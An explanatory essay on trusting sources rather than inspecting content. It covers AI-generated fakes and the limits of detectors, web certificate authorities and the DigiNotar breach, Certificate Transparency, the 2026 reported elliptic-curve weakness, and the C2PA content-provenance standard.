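# Institutional Vouching as a Substitute for Content Authentication

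## What it means to trust the source instead of the content

In institutional vouching, an organisation puts its name behind a message or a person so that others can rely on the organisation instead of checking for themselves. Passports, medical licences and newspaper mastheads work this way. Content authentication instead establishes facts about a single item, such as how someone made a photo and whether anyone altered it afterwards. Vouching has drawn renewed interest since AI software began to produce convincing text, images and video at almost no cost, because a reader who cannot judge a picture by looking at it may still be able to judge its source.

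On 12 July 2026, the office of Mitch McConnell, a US senator from Kentucky, released a photo of him holding a newspaper next to his wife. The public had not seen him for weeks after a fall. Someone who came across the photo online could ask whether it was genuine, or ask who vouched for it.

*No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023* (McCullough, 2026) gathers a good deal of evidence on whether the photo was genuine. Two forensics experts found no trace of AI, and checking tools from Google and OpenAI found none of the markers that those companies' own generators leave behind. The newspaper in the photo was consistent with that day's Washington Post sports page. Even so, one of the experts, Matthew Stamm, said there was no ironclad way to date a photo once it had passed through the internet, and Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told users that the picture was three years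 old. It was much easier to say who vouched for the photo, because only the senator's office had done so at that point.

Six days later, another supposed hospital picture of McConnell spread on X, and this time checking the source settled the matter. Payne (2026), in *NO EVIDENCE Mitch McConnell's Staff Posted Hospital Photo Containing Possible AI Glitches*, looked for it on the senator's website and social media accounts, did not find it, and called his office. "If it's not on our website, then no, I cannot confirm," a representative said.

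Knowing that the earlier photo came from McConnell's office did not settle questions about his health, since an office facing rumours has a motive to pick a reassuring picture. His return to Capitol Hill on 14 September, reported in CBS News' *Mitch McConnell returns to Capitol Hill after monthslong absence* (2026), did more to answer those questions than any inspection of the photo or its sender.

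### Keys, signatures and certificates

A reader can see who published a photo while it is on the publisher's website, but not once people copy it elsewhere. Digital signatures are a way to keep the publisher's identity attached to the file.

Suppose a newspaper called the Harbour Courier wants to sign its photos. Its software generates a linked pair of very large numbers. The Courier keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. Anyone can then use the public key to check that a signature was made with the private key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

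To sign a photo, the software first computes a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered even one pixel. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The reader's software, called a validator, computes the hash again from the copy it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If the signature matches the new hash, the file has not changed since it was signed, and the signer held the private key.

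This doesn't establish whose key it is. A forger can also generate a pair of keys and claim they are the Courier's. So the Courier goes to a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks identities, for instance by testing whether the applicant controls the newspaper's web domain. The CA then issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to the Courier. The validator checks the CA's signature just as it checked the Courier's.

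Mathematics cannot settle whether to trust a CA, so somebody has to decide. The makers of browsers, phones and photo viewers ship their software with a trust list, the set of authorities or signers that the software accepts. A certificate passes if it leads back to this list and fails otherwise, however honest its owner.

Suppose a thief copies the Courier's private key, an event known as key compromise. The thief can then make mathematically valid signatures. Once the Courier reports the theft, the CA can revoke the certificate, declaring it invalid before its expiry date. Revocation helps only if somebody notices the theft and the validator checks for revocations, which not all validators do.

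Some AI companies hide watermarks in the images they generate, but a forger gains by removing them. The blogger falkai, in *Why watermarking deepfakes is useless, and what we should do instead*, compares requiring labels on AI content to requiring counterfeiters to print "fake" on their banknotes. Removing a signature, by contrast, only leaves the forger with an unsigned picture. This protection depends on readers expecting signatures, and few media files carry them so far, although an industry standard called C2PA now attaches signed records to some.

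### Who is speaking, and whether to believe them

All these mechanisms vouch for identity. They attest that a message or key belongs to a named party, but not that the party is right. Suppose a city's water company publishes a signed notice that the tap water is safe to drink, but the water is unsafe because a technician at the company swapped two samples. The certificate is valid, the CA did its job, nobody stole the key, and the text on the reader's screen is exactly what the company wrote. Better cryptography would not help, because the technician made the mistake before the company signed the notice.

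The signature does show who is responsible if the notice turns out to be wrong. The company cannot easily deny issuing it, so it has a reason to be careful with the next one.

Reliability vouching is a different service, which attests that a party's statements or work are generally good. An inspector who accredits the company's laboratory does this, as does a firm that scores news sites for accuracy. Accreditation would not have caught the swapped samples either, since it concerns the laboratory's general record and not Tuesday's test. But unlike a certificate, it gives a reader some reason to believe the notice. An identity also doesn't have to be a legal name. As falkai points out, a pseudonym with a long record of good posts can earn more credit than one with a single post.

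Similarly, authenticating content does not establish that claims about it are true. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of journalists and technologists, uses the example of a photo that shows a piece of a missile outside a school in Israel. Investigators may establish that the photo is authentic and still not know whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile. New York Times reporters had to ask weapons experts about that.

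### The argument for vouching

The case for asking about the source rests on four premises, each of which can be disputed: fakes are easy to make, detectors make mistakes, readers have little time, and a known institution has something to lose.

The economist Gans explains why a fall in the cost of reaching people helps dishonest publishers more than honest ones. The expense used to keep out many who had only falsehoods to offer. Without it everyone publishes more, but the people it had kept out gain the most.

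The historical objection is that fakery was easy and common long ago, and trust survived. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, describes how the photographer Eugène Appert pasted heads onto posed actors to make scenes of atrocities from the Paris Commune of 1871, which sold widely as prints. In 1884 a writer on photography claimed that newspapers altered every photograph to some degree before printing it. This history is good evidence that the problem isn't new, but it is a weaker objection to vouching. In Habgood-Coote's account, the press recovered because news photographers built a profession that treated faking as a disgrace, and readers came to trust the profession. A harder problem for vouching is that AI can also fake institutions. Schellmann and colleagues warn that it can produce a working website, a plausible domain history and invented organisational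 records at minimal cost.

Plenty of evidence shows that detectors err. The benchmark *AIGI-26* (2026) tested 15 published detectors, as released, on images from recent generators, and most scored near 50% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Training on the new images can help: a detector called MAFDNet, trained this way, reached between 83.5% and 99.9% average precision (a measure of how well its scores separate fakes from genuine pictures) across 26 generators. But six other designs with the same retraining reached only 52.9% to 66.1% accuracy on a different collection of images. In *REALIS* (2026), another test set, even detectors tuned for the task fell from 0.87 to 0.65 in the harder setting, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

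Part of the trouble with detectors is that they become outdated. FOX, a detector described in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), correctly classified 99.8% of images in tests on an early version of the generator Stable Diffusion and 76.3% in tests on the much newer GPT-Image-2. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors on 10,866 images that X users had flagged as AI-made between 2023 and 2025. The share of fakes that the detectors caught fell over the period, while false alarms stayed roughly level. Retraining is a remedy, but somebody has to keep doing it.

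When genuine items are rare, even a good detector can pass more fakes than genuine items. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are genuine, and a detector passes 95% of the genuine images and 5% of the fakes. It passes 95 genuine images and 495 of the 9,900 fakes, so only about 16% of the 590 images it passes are genuine.

The result depends heavily on the share of images that are genuine. If one in ten were genuine, 68% of the images that pass would be; if half were, 95%. It is fair to object that the photos most people see are nowhere near 99% fake. But the invented detector is also more accurate than the visual detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), which tests them on realistic images in the state that online sharing leaves them in. Those detectors caught 27.62% of AI images and raised false alarms on 11.60% of genuine photos. At those rates, about 1.2% of the images that pass in the example would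 be genuine, hardly better than the 1% expected from picking at random.

By the same arithmetic, the invented detector rejects 9,410 images, all but five of them fake, so a rejection is strong evidence that an image is fake, while a pass is only weak evidence that it is genuine. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes this pattern in the McConnell pictures. An invisible watermark exposed an earlier fake of the senator on life support, but no tool could prove the real photo genuine. Choosing a source changes the mix of images being checked. Nearly all the photos from a careful news agency are genuine, so for someone who looks only at those, a detector's pass is much stronger evidence.

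Schellmann and colleagues note that people meet more claims in a day than they could check, so they rely on quick signals such as search ranking, likes and a professional-looking page, all of which AI or bots can counterfeit. According to Gans, readers long ago solved a similar problem by picking a few outlets and letting them do the filtering. But lack of time is a reason to use some shortcut, not necessarily an institution's name. Software could instead check a record made in the camera. Grinstein (2026), in *How AI Is Accelerating Our Flawed Relationship With Documentary Truth*, presents the work of Starling Lab, which signs media at the moment of capture so that outsiders can confirm a file's history without relying solely on the reputation of a central authority. This reduces what readers have to take on faith, but they must still trust the camera maker who installs the key, and Grinstein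 grants that such a record does not settle what the footage means.

The most important premise is that a known institution has something to lose. An anonymous account that posts a fake can start again under another name, whereas a newspaper that does so damages a reputation it took decades to build. Some newsrooms are protective enough of their reputation to avoid outside authentication systems. Schellmann and Kshirsagar heard from a participant in the Princeton workshop whose organisation had declined to join C2PA because it saw its brand as its credibility and thought a second credential might weaken it.

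But the penalty works only if the audience imposes it. *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) argues that a certificate of authenticity is useless to people who distrust the certifier or no longer care whether content is authentic. In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, the philosopher Harris argues that trusted sources can guarantee video, but concedes that audiences who trust a bad source will overlook even crude manipulation. An outlet whose readers want a falsehood may lose more by correcting it than by printing it. So this premise holds only for some institutions with some audiences, and anyone who relies on it has to know which.

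### The chance that a vouched message is true

The two kinds of vouching can be combined in a simple rule. If a message has probability q of coming from its stated source, and that source has probability r of being right, the message is true with probability of about q × r.

If a source is right 98% of the time, r = 0.98. When q is 0.999 because the message arrived through a well-secured channel, the chance that the message is true is about 0.98. When q is 0.7 because anyone could have copied the logo, that chance drops to about 0.69, even though the source is just as careful.

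The rule is approximate because a forged message may happen to be true. The full formula for the chance that a message is true is q × r + (1 − q) × f, where f is the chance that a forgery is true. The rule omits the second term, which is the same as setting f to zero. This is the cautious choice, because people who forge a message in someone else's name usually want to say something that person would not.

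Since the product cannot exceed either factor, improving only one of them soon stops helping. Signatures and certificates push q towards 1 but don't change r, so the product is still 0.6 for a perfectly secured source that is right 60% of the time. For the McConnell photo of 12 July, q was close to 1, and the reasonable doubts were about r, meaning whether the picture gave a fair idea of the senator's condition. For the picture that surfaced on X six days later, q was close to zero.

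Both q and r vary within a single institution. Forgers concentrate on the messages that benefit them most, so an urgent password request with a bank's logo has a far lower q than a monthly newsletter with the same logo. The value of r depends on the subject. A politician's office may be reliable about the date of a hearing but less so about the politician's health.

### Testimony and its backstop

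Philosophers use "testimony" to mean learning from what other people say, and most of what anyone knows about distant events comes that way. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) starts from the common view that a hearer may accept testimony unless there is some reason to doubt it. This is reasonable partly because speakers are expected to be sincere and competent, and those who aren't get a reputation as liars or fools. Even a speaker with no good will therefore has a reason to meet those expectations. Institutional vouching is assumed to work the same way, because institutions also have something to lose.

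Rini adds that audio and film recordings have backed up this arrangement for well over a century. Recordings correct particular falsehoods. President Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Recordings also give anyone who might be on tape a reason to speak carefully. They can do both because they are more like perception than testimony. On this account, a viewer of a photo does not depend on the photographer's honesty in the way that a viewer of a painting depends on the painter's.

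Deepfakes can weaken recordings as evidence even if they fool no one. Once the public knows that recordings can be fabricated, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. After enough of these disputes, Rini argues, recordings become another form of testimony, "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator." If so, institutional vouching becomes unavoidable but also less safe. The tape that ended Nixon's presidency was evidence against an institution, and a dishonest institution has less to fear if recordings count only when some institution vouches for them.

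Habgood-Coote replies that viewers of recordings have always relied on a social practice, in which photographers, editors and publishers follow norms and punish those who break them. This practice was often poor. On this view, deepfakes make recordings less reliable to some degree but don't change what kind of evidence recordings are. He also questions whether testimony needs a different kind of evidence to back it up, since people can check sources of testimony against one another.

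The reply is persuasive on the history, and the idea of mutual checking suggests that readers look for a second source that would have noticed if the first were wrong. This works only to the extent that the sources are independent. Many aides vouched for Nixon in public, but they were all relying on his word.

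## Web certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

The largest working system of identity vouching runs inside web browsers, where most people never notice it. When a reader opens the Harbour Courier's website, the connection passes through a router, an internet provider and often several other networks. Whoever controls one of them can send the reader to a different machine. An impostor can copy the page's appearance exactly, so the browser asks for a certificate.

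### From the website to the root list

The Courier's server sends its certificate, which ties a public key to the Courier's domain name. The browser checks that this name matches the address the reader asked for and that the certificate hasn't expired. Then it usually has two signatures to check, because a CA keeps its most important key, the root key, offline and uses it only to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys. Those intermediate keys sign the certificates for websites. The browser follows the signatures from the site's certificate back to the root key and accepts the certificate only if that root is on its trust list.

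Certificates are public, so an impostor could send a copy of the Courier's. The server must therefore also sign data from the current connection with its private key, which an impostor wouldn't have. The browser and server then encrypt the rest of the connection.

The CA has usually checked only that the applicant controls the domain. It asks the applicant to place a particular file on the site, or a particular record in the domain's entry in the DNS, the internet's address book. A dishonest applicant can pass this test, and so can the owner of a look-alike domain.

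With few exceptions, a root list puts no limit on which sites a CA may vouch for. Even if the Courier chose a careful CA, a careless one could still issue a certificate for the Courier's name to somebody else, and browsers would accept both certificates. Suppose the list holds 100 CAs, and each has a 0.5% chance of a serious break-in in a given year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, whichever CA the Courier uses.

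Site owners can publish a DNS record that names the CAs they use, and industry rules require every CA to check for it before issuing a certificate. This prevents honest mistakes, but an intruder who controls a CA's machines can skip the check.

### The break-in of 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued certificates for websites, for Dutch government services, and for electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs how an intruder took over DigiNotar.

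The intruder first got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The machines that issued certificates were on a separate part of the network with no direct internet connection, so the intruder tunnelled to them through other compromised computers, reaching them on 1 July. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT could not establish whether the intruder was one person or several.

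In Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, Prins (2011) found that DigiNotar had put its certificate-issuing servers in a very secure room but left them reachable from its management network. A single username and a weak password gave access to all of them. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection.

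The intruder does not seem to have needed a copy of DigiNotar's private keys. The company kept them in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key. Staff activated each key with a smartcard. Some keys were evidently active in July, so the intruder could make the module sign whatever he liked. This still counts as key compromise, because he could use the keys.

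DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, after repairing an automatic test that had stopped working. The test checked the certificates that the servers had issued against the company's administrative records, and the two did not match. Staff revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. By the end of the month they believed the matter was under control. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, faults the company for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities.

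DigiNotar had missed at least one certificate. It covered every address ending in google.com, including Gmail, and its serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records, so staff did not know to revoke it. When a browser checked whether the certificate was still valid, DigiNotar's system returned "good", as it normally did for any serial number it had no record of.

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that the Chrome browser had blocked Gmail with a warning. Chrome detected the false certificate only because Google had built in an extra test for its own sites. The certificate would have passed the standard checks, so browsers without that test would have shown no warning.

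According to Prins, DigiNotar's log shows that validity queries about the Google certificate rose quickly from 4 August and continued until DigiNotar revoked it on the evening of 29 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses behind those queries, 95% of them in Iran, while a sample of the rest consisted mainly of proxies and similar relays. They call this a very rough measure of the number of victims, since many people can share an address and some older browsers never sent such queries. The attacker had probably planted false DNS entries, so that people who typed Google's address reached his machines. There he could collect passwords and login cookies, and with access to someone's email he could reset their passwords on other services.

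Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was not exhaustive. The certificates were for Google, Facebook, Skype, Twitter and the anonymity network Tor, along with the CIA and its British and Israeli counterparts. The investigators concluded that the intruder wanted to spy on people in Iran, and several traces suggested that he was there too.

Revoking the 531 known fraudulent certificates would not have been enough. The intruder had deleted or altered database records, and he controlled the servers that held the logs, so the logs could not be trusted to show every certificate he had issued. He may also have been able to make certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Nobody could reliably tell the genuine certificates from the fraudulent ones, so all of them had to be rejected.

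On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and moved to take over its operations. Most browser makers that had not yet removed the company from their trust lists then did so. On 20 September, 23 days after the forum post, a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt. On 1 November the company's administrators revoked most of its remaining public certificates, but they left those of the Dutch tax administration in force because the tax office preferred to add safeguards and accept the remaining risk.

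The DigiNotar case complicates the premise that a known institution can be trusted because it has something to lose. DigiNotar lost its whole business, but a company that sells only trust also has a strong reason to handle a break-in quietly. The threat of ruin may have made DigiNotar less open while doing little to improve its password security.

### Public logs

Between 10 July and 28 August, Google had no way to learn that someone else held a certificate for its name. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency after the DigiNotar affair and published it as an internet specification in 2013. It lets domain owners find such certificates by making certificates public as CAs issue them.

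Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a near-final version to several public logs, which are run by Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and a few other organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours. The CA includes the timestamps in the finished certificate. A browser that enforces the system rejects any certificate without enough timestamps from logs it recognises. Chrome has applied this rule to all certificates issued since May 2018, and Apple adopted a similar one later that year.

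The logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but can't remove or change old ones without being found out. This works through a hash tree. In a log with eight certificates, A to H, the log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH, and hashes those in pairs to get ABCD and EFGH. It then combines these two into a single root hash, which it signs. Changing any certificate would change the root.

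Suppose someone wants proof that certificate C is in the log. The log supplies three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The checker hashes C, combines the result with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH to get the root. If this root equals the signed root, C is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to it. Eight entries take three hashes, since 2^3 = 8, and a billion entries take about 30, since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a billion entries is under a kilobyte.

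A similar proof shows that the log has kept its old entries. Suppose a checker saved the root, ABCD, when the log held only A to D. The log now supplies EFGH, and the checker combines the two. If the log had replaced B in the meantime, the result would not match the new root. A dishonest log could still show different trees to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive. Browsers normally check only the signed timestamps and leave the proofs to others.

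The Courier can subscribe to a monitoring service that reads all new log entries and alerts it whenever a certificate for its name appears. If the Courier did not request the certificate, it can demand that the CA revoke it. Had this system existed in 2011, the intruder would have had to log the Google certificate, or browsers would have rejected it. Google could then have found it within a day or so rather than after seven weeks.

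Certificate Transparency detects false certificates but does not prevent them. A log accepts any certificate that chains to a recognised root, whether or not the site owner wanted it. An attacker can use a false certificate until someone notices it and browsers stop accepting it, and victims get no warning in that time.

Detection also depends on someone checking the logs. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare disclosed that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. The certificates had been appearing in public logs since February 2024, and Cloudflare, which runs logs and sells monitoring, acknowledged that it had failed to spot them. Among the main keepers of root lists, only Microsoft included Fina, so users of most browsers were not exposed.

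### How browser makers discipline CAs

Browser makers could also use the logs as evidence against CAs that had issued certificates improperly without any break-in. The first large case was Symantec, then one of the biggest CAs. In 2015 Google found in the logs that a Symantec subsidiary had issued certificates for google.com without Google's knowledge, apparently as a test. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper Symantec certificates the same way. Google's inquiry grew from 127 certificates to at least 30,000, issued over several years, partly through outside firms that Symantec had not supervised properly. Symantec replied that only the 127 were faulty and that they had harmed no consumers.

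Google could act without winning that argument. It announced that Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018, and other browser makers made similar plans. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, before the first deadline.

Entrust, a long-established CA, lost its place on browsers' lists of trusted CAs in 2024, although no one had broken in or shown that an attacker had used an Entrust certificate to deceive anybody. Entrust had issued thousands of certificates that lacked a required detail, then resisted revoking them as quickly as the rules demanded. Google said that Entrust had repeatedly fallen short of the rules and failed to keep its promises to improve. Chrome would accept no Entrust certificate whose earliest log timestamp was after 11 November 2024, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, set a date later that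 month. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another CA, Sectigo, in 2025.

Certificates from before the cut-off kept working until they expired, so Entrust's customers had time to switch. The logs made this gentler penalty practical, because a CA could evade a deadline by backdating its certificates, but it can't backdate a timestamp from someone else's log.

Removing a CA from browsers harms websites that did nothing wrong, and removing a larger CA harms more of them. Browser makers could drop DigiNotar within days but took more than a year with Symantec. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, now provides certificates to over 750 million websites, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026). Removing it overnight would put warnings on a large part of the web, so the threat to do so is hardly credible.

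Shorter certificate lifetimes help with this problem, and with the weakness of revocation. An attacker who controls a victim's connection can often block the query about whether a certificate is still valid, and many browsers have traditionally carried on when no answer came. Expiry does not depend on a query, since the date is in the certificate. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers set common rules, adopted a proposal from Apple to cut the maximum lifetime in stages:

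| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

By 2029 a CA will also have to recheck at least every ten days that the applicant controls the domain in order to issue new certificates. Sites will need software that renews certificates automatically, which should make it easier for them to leave a failing CA.

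Short certificate lifetimes limit damage only roughly. With a 47-day limit, the false Google certificate of 10 July 2011 would have expired on 26 August, three days before DigiNotar revoked it and three weeks after the mass interception began.

### Who holds the power

CAs issue the certificates, but a few browser makers decide which CAs to trust. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the four most important root lists. Even a company as large as Cloudflare, which plans to issue its own certificates from early 2027, has had to apply to four root programmes, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*.

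The CA/Browser Forum votes on its rules, but browser makers can set stricter ones on their own. In 2019 the CAs voted down a proposal to cut certificate lifetimes to 398 days. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would impose that limit anyway, and the rest of the industry complied. When Apple proposed the 47-day schedule in 2025, no CA voted against it.

There is a good case for leaving this power with the browser makers. Their users suffer when a CA fails, and they do much of their questioning of CAs in public. But Google, for example, makes the most popular browser, runs logs, operates a CA and owns some of the most visited sites, so it is judging its competitors. A CA that a browser maker stops trusting can argue its case, but has no independent body to appeal to.

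In 2024 the European Union tried to take back part of this power with a law that obliges browsers to recognise a class of website certificates from providers that European governments have approved. Several hundred security researchers had objected to a draft, fearing it would stop browser makers from removing a bad CA. The final law allows precautionary measures when concerns about a security breach are substantiated. The DigiNotar case supports the researchers' worry. The Dutch regulator had registered the company as a provider of legally binding signatures, and it ended that registration on 14 September 2011, eleven days after the government had publicly withdrawn its trust in the company.

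### If the signatures themselves fail

Everything so far assumes that nobody can sign without the private key. DigiNotar's intruder had to break in, and he left traces. If someone found a practical way to compute private keys from public ones, there would be no break-in to detect, because every browser contains the CAs' public keys.

Many CAs and websites sign with ECDSA, an algorithm based on elliptic curves. The private key is a very large number k, and the public key is the point Q = kG, found by adding a fixed point G on the curve to itself k times. Computing Q from k is quick. On P-256, the most widely used curve, the best published method for recovering k from Q takes around 2^128 steps, far more than any computer can perform, though no one has proved that a faster method does not exist.

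On 2 December 2026, US agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet." They described these as mathematical flaws that had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name an algorithm or mention signatures, and they are withholding their methods.

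The official warnings differed in tone. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" in its own notice, while a joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) adds that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

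The two companies have not told the public whether signatures are affected, but there is indirect evidence that they might be. On 3 December, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting CA keys that use ECDSA, a signature algorithm, with the P-256 curve. A little over three months is very short notice for such a change, and the only reason Google gave was "increased urgency". Its preferred replacements include older algorithms with larger keys, which would make sense if the weakness affected only smaller curves, or if Google was just being cautious.

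A few days later the New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the companies had found a serious attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that needs no quantum computer. Slashdot's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), says that one of those people thought the attack affected only a weaker version, and that the newspaper could not establish how severe it was or which curves were involved. According to the summary, officials mainly worried that a state such as China could find the same weakness and use it to break into protected data. They also feared that it could decrypt data it had already stolen. But if the attack recovers private keys from public ones, it would also let an attacker forge signatures on the same curve.

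Someone who has recorded encrypted traffic can decrypt it years later, but a forged certificate can't deceive a browser about a connection that has already ended. Replacing vulnerable CA keys in time would therefore fully protect future visits to websites against forged certificates. Replacing CA keys first makes sense because a forger with a CA's key can impersonate any site, while one with the Courier's key can impersonate only the Courier. Google merely encourages individual sites to move their own keys away from P-256.

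Certificate Transparency would offer only partial protection in the meantime. A forger with a CA's key would still need timestamps from the logs, and requesting them would expose the certificate. But the logs also sign their timestamps, and the 2013 specification allows them to use the same P-256 curve. A forger who could break that curve might forge the timestamps without the certificate appearing in any log.

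Britain's cybersecurity officials do not currently see a danger of ordinary criminals carrying out such an attack, and they expect it to remain a matter for national security agencies. That is reassuring for online shoppers, but less so for people like the Gmail users of 2011, because states are interested in mass surveillance.

The long-term remedy is a new kind of signature. Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) sets early February 2027 as the target for certificates that use ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards that Anthropic and OpenAI describe as unaffected. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a P-256 signature, and a secure connection involves several signatures, so replacing the current ones directly would slow browsing. A new design, Merkle Tree Certificates, avoids this by putting a batch of certificates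 into a hash tree and signing the batch once. Each site then sends a short inclusion proof of the kind that Certificate Transparency uses. Google plans to support the design in Chrome early in 2027, and most other major browser makers have announced that they will too.

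## C2PA and the forged Nikon photographs

A web certificate protects a connection, so it stops helping once a reader saves a photo from the Harbour Courier's website and posts it somewhere else. C2PA puts a signed record inside the file, so the record can travel with the picture. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Provenance means who or what made a file, when, and how it changed afterwards. The coalition released the first version of its standard in December 2021. Users see the records under the name Content Credentials.

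The C2PA standard uses the same kind of certificate as secure websites, with a chain of certificate authorities that leads back to a trust list (C2PA, 2025). Several of the standard's problems arise because a reader may check a photo years after the camera signed it, whereas a browser checks a server's signature within moments.

### What a record contains

Suppose a Courier photographer uses a camera that supports the standard. When she takes a picture, the camera adds a record called a manifest to the image file. Version 2.3 of the technical specification sets out the manifest's structure (C2PA, 2026). The manifest contains assertions, which are separate statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the location or a list of edits. Two assertions are compulsory here. One records whether the file is new or began as an existing file, and the other is a hash of the image, which ties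 the manifest to that picture alone. The camera then creates a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with the camera's private key.

That one signature protects everything on the list. If someone changes a pixel, the image no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If they replace that hash, the assertion no longer matches its own hash in the claim. If they update the claim as well, the signature is no longer valid, and they can't sign as the camera without its private key.

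The image hash cannot cover every byte of the file, because the file also holds the manifest, which contains the hash. The camera leaves the manifest's bytes out of the hash, and the omitted bytes are called an exclusion range. Camera makers can also exclude other data, such as the GPS location, so that a photographer can delete it later without invalidating the signature.

The claim also separates the assertions the signer vouches for from those it only collected. A caption typed by the photographer is in the second group, so the signature shows that the caption was there when the camera signed, but not that the signer vouches for it.

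When the Courier's picture editor crops the photo in software that supports the standard, the software adds another manifest, with a new hash and its own signature, and keeps the camera's manifest as history. A validator can still check the camera's signature, but it no longer has the uncropped picture to compare with the old hash. It relies on the editing software having made that comparison when opening the file. The software can also delete assertions from the camera's manifest, such as a location that would put someone in danger. It must record the deletion, and it may not delete the hash or the list of edits.

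A social network that shrinks a photo also breaks the hash, because the file's bytes change, and a validator cannot tell this from tampering. The standard therefore also allows a looser link, either an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from its content. Software can use this link to find a copy of the manifest in an online store. The link survives shrinking because it tolerates small changes, so it can't prove that nobody altered the picture.

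### From the hash to a trusted signer

Certificates expire, but people may want to check a photo decades later. The signing software can therefore send a hash of its signature to a time-stamping authority, an organisation that signs the hash together with the current time. This timestamp proves that the signature existed before the certificate expired. The coalition recommends timestamps but does not require them, and a camera without an internet connection can't get one when it takes the picture. A record without a timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires.

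A validator can reach three verdicts, each stronger than the last. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the rules of the format. It is "valid" if the signature also matches and the certificate was in date and, as far as the validator can determine, not revoked. It is "trusted" only if the certificate also leads back to a trust list. Anyone can make their own certificate and produce a valid manifest, so a "valid" verdict shows only that somebody signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.

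C2PA combines content authentication with institutional vouching. The hash is a form of content authentication because it concerns one specific file. A reader can accept the other assertions only by trusting the signer. The coalition's diagram of its trust model places the reader outside the model, as the person who decides whether the assertions are true.

The trusted signer of most photos is a product, not a person or a newspaper. Version 2.0 of the standard, released in January 2024, introduced an official trust list for hardware and software and removed the fields that identified people. The certificate on the Courier photographer's picture would therefore identify her camera. In the terms used earlier, a trusted signature brings q close to 1 but doesn't change r, the chance that the camera is right.

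Publishers who want their own name on a picture need lists other than the official one. The specification lets validators accept other lists alongside it, and a separate register exists for verified news publishers. A reader can also keep a private address book of trusted certificates, which might include one that the Courier handed over in person. The specification forbids software makers to fill in this address book in advance. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* reports that the UK government was trialling C2PA records on some of its own content in October 2026.

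### The conformance program and the frozen list

In the standard's early years, validators relied on an interim trust list. The coalition has replaced it with a conformance program, which the Content Authenticity Initiative describes in *Raising the bar for trust*. Adobe and others founded the initiative in 2019, and it makes open-source tools for the standard. After the program's soft launch in June 2025, makers of cameras, phones and software began to submit products. Certificate authorities on the official trust list issue certificates to products that conform. Products can qualify at two security levels, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one.

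The program adds a kind of reliability vouching, because a certificate from a certificate authority on the official list attests both which product signed a file and that the product met the coalition's standards for creating and protecting records.

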